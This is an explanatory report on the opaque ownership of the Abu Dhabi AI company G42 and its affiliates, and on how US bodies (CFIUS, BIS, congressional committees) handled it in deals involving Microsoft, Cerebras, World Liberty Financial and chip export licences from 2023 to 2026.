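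Royal Group remained in control after the transfer because it holds about 61% of IHC, but its financial interest changed. If Royal Group previously owned all of Chimera, IHC's other shareholders gained a claim on about 39% of Chimera's value, including its stake in Lunate. IHC presented the move as a way to combine businesses from finance to mining and run them on a much larger scale.

The 2025 plan would put these businesses inside a listed subsidiary of IHC. According to the announcement on Zawya, Multiply Group, an investment company that IHC already controlled, would absorb 2PointZero and the food company Ghitha Holding and be renamed 2PointZero Group. In exchange, Multiply would issue IHC's companies about 23.36 billion new shares, or 67.6% of the resulting total of 34.56 billion. IHC would keep its existing stake in Multiply.

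The merger would add another layer of outside shareholders to Lunate's ownership. If IHC held the minimum of 67.6%, Royal Group's look-through interest in the merged company would be about 41% (0.612 × 0.676), but Royal Group would still control the merged company through IHC. IHC expected to complete the merger by mid-November 2025. AlMheiri's biography in the report that Space42 signed in March 2026 mentions "2PointZero Group", the merged company's planned name, which suggests the merger went ahead.

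IHC argued that the merger would create a group with AED 120 billion in assets that could cut costs and build an integrated energy business. Shareholders would also gain exposure to energy and consumer goods through one listed company.

### The price when one owner is on both sides

Critics of transfers like these object that the controlling owner can influence both the buyer and the seller when they set the price. Suppose Royal Group owns all of a business and sells it to IHC for AED 100 million more than it is worth. Royal Group gains 100 million as the seller and loses about 61 million through its IHC shares. IHC's other shareholders lose the remaining 39 million or so. If the price is 100 million too low, the other shareholders gain about 39 million.

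It is unclear which of these happened with 2PointZero, because IHC's announcement gave no price. IHC described the deal as combining "entities under common control", and the accounts for such deals may not show whether the price was fair. When Presight acquires a business from a company under the same control, for example, it normally records the business at its old book value. In an ordinary acquisition, it would have to estimate what the business was worth on the day of purchase.

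The 2025 merger raised the same problem for Multiply's outside shareholders. IHC apparently owned all of 2PointZero but only part of Multiply, so a higher valuation of 2PointZero would give IHC more of the merged company and them less. The plan required approval from shareholders and regulators, but the shareholder vote would protect them less if IHC could vote its own shares.

The merger that created Space42 had stronger safeguards. Bayanat and Yahsat each obtained an independent fairness opinion, one from Houlihan Lokey and the other from FTI Capital Advisors. Mubadala, Yahsat's main shareholder, also had a financial reason to resist a low price for Yahsat, because it had no direct stake in Bayanat.

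## How US officials dealt with the ownership, 2023 to 2026

US officials have looked into G42's owners and affiliates mainly when the company wanted shares in US companies or American chips. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in US businesses for national security risk. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which foreign companies may receive advanced chips.

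CFIUS needs to know who controls an investor, including whether a government does. It can review even a minority purchase if the US company works with sensitive technology and the investor would gain a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to private technical information. The parties must notify CFIUS in some cases, such as when a foreign government holds at least 49% of the investor and the investor takes at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive US business. Whether G42 had to notify CFIUS of a purchase could therefore depend on how much of G42 Mubadala owns, which has not been disclosed.

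According to the first prospectus of Cerebras, an American AI chip maker, the chip export rules that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in October 2023 required a licence for shipments to a group of countries that included the UAE. They also required one for shipments to any company whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Shipments to G42 in the UAE therefore needed a licence whoever owned it, but its owners and affiliates could affect whether BIS granted one, because an affiliate in China might pass the technology on.

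Both bodies can ask for shareholder lists in confidence. Officials may therefore know who owns G42 even though the public does not.

### The House committee's request

In a letter dated 3 January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List. Foreign organisations on that list need a licence to receive US technology, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often refuses to grant one.

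Gallagher alleged that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. The letter said G42 had active relationships with Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, and BGI, a genetics company, both already under US restrictions. Citing documents the committee had seen but did not publish, it said G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was part of a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported the Chinese military. It also warned that American research could reach China through G42's partnerships with universities and laboratories.

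Most of this concerned known or alleged business ties, which would have worried the committee regardless of who owned G42. The letter named Mubadala and Silver Lake as key investors but included no question about who owned the rest of the company.

Ownership mattered more to the claim about DarkMatter, the Emirati cyber-intelligence company. The letter called DarkMatter a "corporate affiliate" of G42, and five of the 13 companies had DarkMatter in their names, but the letter cited no shareholding to support the claim. Four years earlier, G42 had told the Associated Press that it had no connection to DarkMatter. Shareholder records for the companies could have shown whether the letter or G42 was right.

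G42 had already begun to make concessions over Huawei. In December 2023, Xiao said the company would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware (Fortune, 2023). Huawei had until then supplied servers and other data centre equipment. BIS did not add G42 to the Entity List, and by 2025 it was approving chip exports to the company.

### The Chinese investments and Lunate

In February 2024, G42 said it had divested from China, where its investments had included shares in ByteDance. Gallagher said he was "glad to see G42 reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies", NBC Miami reported.

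Five months later, Bloomberg reported that the asset manager Lunate was taking on G42's China fund. Lunate's majority owner was Chimera, a Royal Group business that IHC had arranged to receive through 2PointZero. Sheikh Tahnoon chaired G42, Royal Group and IHC, so the fund had stayed within his business network. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan 2026 staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, cites the story as a sign that G42 had tried to obscure its ties to Beijing.

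The objection is that a transfer between companies with the same owner leaves the same people with the same interest in China. The accounts that name Fount Trust as the ultimate parent of both G42's group and IHC strengthen this objection, but they date from 2026 and do not prove that one owner controlled both sides of the transfer in July 2024. Lunate may also have taken over only the management of the fund, with the underlying investors unchanged.

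Moving the fund to a company that does not run G42's data centres could help if officials feared that G42 would pass chips to Chinese business partners, but it would have achieved little if they feared that China had influence over Sheikh Tahnoon through his investments. In that case the undisclosed ownership was itself a problem, because outsiders could not tell a real sale from an internal reorganisation.

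### Microsoft's conditions

Microsoft's April 2024 investment in G42 came with conditions about China. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, G42 removed Huawei equipment and moved computing work to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. Microsoft said that a binding agreement with the American and Emirati governments, which it called the first of its kind, supported the deal.

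In July 2024, the Republican chairmen of the House foreign affairs and China committees, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's links to China before the partnership went further. They were worried that sensitive technology would leave the United States, and a list of G42's shareholders would not have resolved that concern.

The Microsoft deal is the best evidence that American shareholders improved oversight of G42. Microsoft could now inspect how G42 used its technology, and had a director who could question management. But Silver Lake's co-chief executive had been on the board since April 2021, and Huawei was still a supplier more than two years later. The written conditions and G42's need for American chips probably influenced G42 more than having an American shareholder did.

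Microsoft also sells to G42 and profits if G42 grows, so it has a reason to avoid a public dispute. A seat on G42's board does not let Microsoft see what happens at Lunate or Royal Group.

### Cerebras

G42 was both an investor in Cerebras and by far its largest customer. Cerebras's 2024 and 2026 prospectuses give these figures:

| Year | Cerebras's revenue | G42's share | Approximate revenue from G42 |
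| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $78.7 million | 83% | $65 million |
| 2024 | $290.3 million | 85% | $247 million |
| 2025 | $510.0 million | 24% | $122 million |

G42 agreed to buy another $335 million of Cerebras shares by April 2025, which would have raised its stake to more than 5%, according to GovCon Wire (2024). The two companies voluntarily notified CFIUS, then changed the agreement so that G42 would receive non-voting shares. They withdrew the notice because they believed CFIUS had no jurisdiction over such shares.

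Giving up the votes would have limited G42's power as a shareholder, but G42 could still have put pressure on the company as a customer, because it provided more than four-fifths of the company's revenue.

The review nevertheless continued and delayed Cerebras's plan to list on the stock market. On 31 March 2025, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). The Senate Democrats describe this as CFIUS approving G42's investment, but Cerebras's wording could also mean that CFIUS had accepted the argument about non-voting shares. CFIUS did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

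By December 2025, G42 was no longer on Cerebras's list of investors, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). It is unclear whether G42 had sold its existing shares or moved them to an affiliate, or whether it ever completed the $335 million purchase.

Cerebras recorded a gain of $363 million in 2025 from a change in, or the end of, a "forward contract liability" (Cerebras, 2026). It had recorded a loss of $401 million on the same item in 2024. An agreement to sell shares later at a fixed price can create such a liability, so the gain may reflect the end of the agreement with G42.

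Cerebras still depended on connected customers in Abu Dhabi in 2025, even though G42's share of its revenue had fallen from 85% to 24%. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), in Abu Dhabi, provided another 62%, and Cerebras describes the university and G42 as related parties. Together they accounted for 86% of revenue, about $439 million. Xiao also held a leadership position at MBZUAI, according to the House committee's letter. A large contract with OpenAI, signed in December 2025, should reduce Cerebras's dependence on G42 and MBZUAI.

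### Aryam Investment 1 and World Liberty Financial

In January 2025, four days before Donald Trump's inauguration, a company called Aryam Investment 1 bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase on 31 January 2026 and linked Aryam to Sheikh Tahnoon. According to Senate Banking Democrats, who draw on that investigation, at least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities up front, and at least $31 million to the family of Steve Witkoff, a World Liberty co-founder whom Trump had chosen as his Middle East envoy.

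Xiao and Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel, joined World Liberty's board after the investment. Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while continuing to work at G42. These appointments connect G42's management to the investment, but they do not show that G42 paid for any of it or owns part of Aryam.

During the year the purchase was secret, Cerebras settled its issues with CFIUS, the US and the UAE negotiated a large chip deal, and the Commerce Department approved exports to G42. Congress and the public did not know about the investor, so they could not ask whether the president's family had a conflict of interest. Hidden ownership caused this harm, which would have existed even if G42 had never done business with China.

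The Senate Democrats list ten policy steps that benefited the UAE after the purchase and raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. The timing justifies the question but does not show that the purchase caused any of the decisions. The staff report is also careless about ownership, calling MGX "owned and controlled by Tahnoon" although he is known only to chair it and Mubadala was a founding partner. It also says G42 provided "U.S. technology" that improved Chinese missiles, but the headline of the Financial Times story it cites refers to "UAE technology".

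World Liberty and the White House denied that the investment had influenced US policy. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, denied that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had. He said the United States wanted to export AI chips. According to TNW, he added that officials had checked G42 thoroughly and that, as far as he knew, it had cut its links to China.

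### The November 2025 approval

Fortune (2025) reported that the chip deal under discussion in May 2025 would have let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year. One-fifth would have gone to G42 and the rest to US companies building data centres in the country. American ownership was thus already a safeguard in the plan, since US companies would have run most of the new computing power.

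On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised the export of the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to G42. That was about a third of the 100,000 a year that negotiators had discussed for the company.

G42 said a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment, approved under BIS guidelines, would govern the use of the chips. It later agreed to build a "common operating picture", which Helberg said would let US officials confirm that nobody was using G42's computing clusters in breach of export rules. After meeting UAE officials in March 2026, the State Department acknowledged G42's progress on compliance, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The two governments also planned more technical exchanges on investment screening.

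This kind of monitoring could detect a prohibited Chinese user even if the public does not know who owns G42, but it would not reveal who profits from the company or who has invested in an American politician's business.

### The July 2026 rule and "U.S. companies"

BIS replaced case-by-case licences for G42 with a temporary exemption in a rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule, in force since 10 July, treats buyers in the UAE differently according to who they are:

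| Buyer in the UAE | Access to advanced chips |
| --- | --- |
| UAE government agencies | No licence needed |
| State-owned corporations | Not covered by the government's exemption |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Eight US companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |

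If G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by the April deadline, they must apply to keep their approval. The Commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

The rule does not define a "U.S. company", which could mean one headquartered in the United States, incorporated there, or with a majority of American shareholders. For the eight American companies, the rule refers to headquarters. Their approval covers their subsidiaries, so G42 might also qualify if Microsoft bought a controlling stake. The rule does not require G42 to publish its shareholders or explain who is behind Fount Trust.

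If the test is majority ownership, the missing percentages matter. If Microsoft, Silver Lake and the Dalio Family Office together hold 20% of G42, American investors would need to buy another 31% from the other shareholders for a bare majority. If the three already hold 40%, American investors would need only another 11%.

G42 appears to be considering such a sale. In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was thinking of selling some shares to US investors. In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, with a new US entity as another option. G42 told Bloomberg it does not comment on confidential discussions.

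Unlike a minority investor in Abu Dhabi, a majority owner in the United States would have to answer to American regulators and could replace G42's management. But the sale agreement could leave Fount Trust with vetoes or the right to appoint the chairman, so officials would need to read the shareholder agreement as well as the ownership percentages to know who controlled G42.

The July rule also reduces some mandatory CFIUS filings for UAE companies investing in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026). Whether a filing is mandatory can depend on whether the US company would need an export licence to send its technology to the investor, so looser export rules can remove the requirement.

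BIS tightened the rules on remote access to chips four months later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The law firm does not list G42's exemption or its April deadline among the main changes, so both appear to stand.

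The exemption would not protect G42 from this new requirement. BIS put the remote-access rule in the part of the regulations that restricts particular uses and users, and it said in July that approved buyers remain subject to that part. G42 therefore has to know who ultimately owns its large customers, although its own ultimate owner has not been publicly disclosed.
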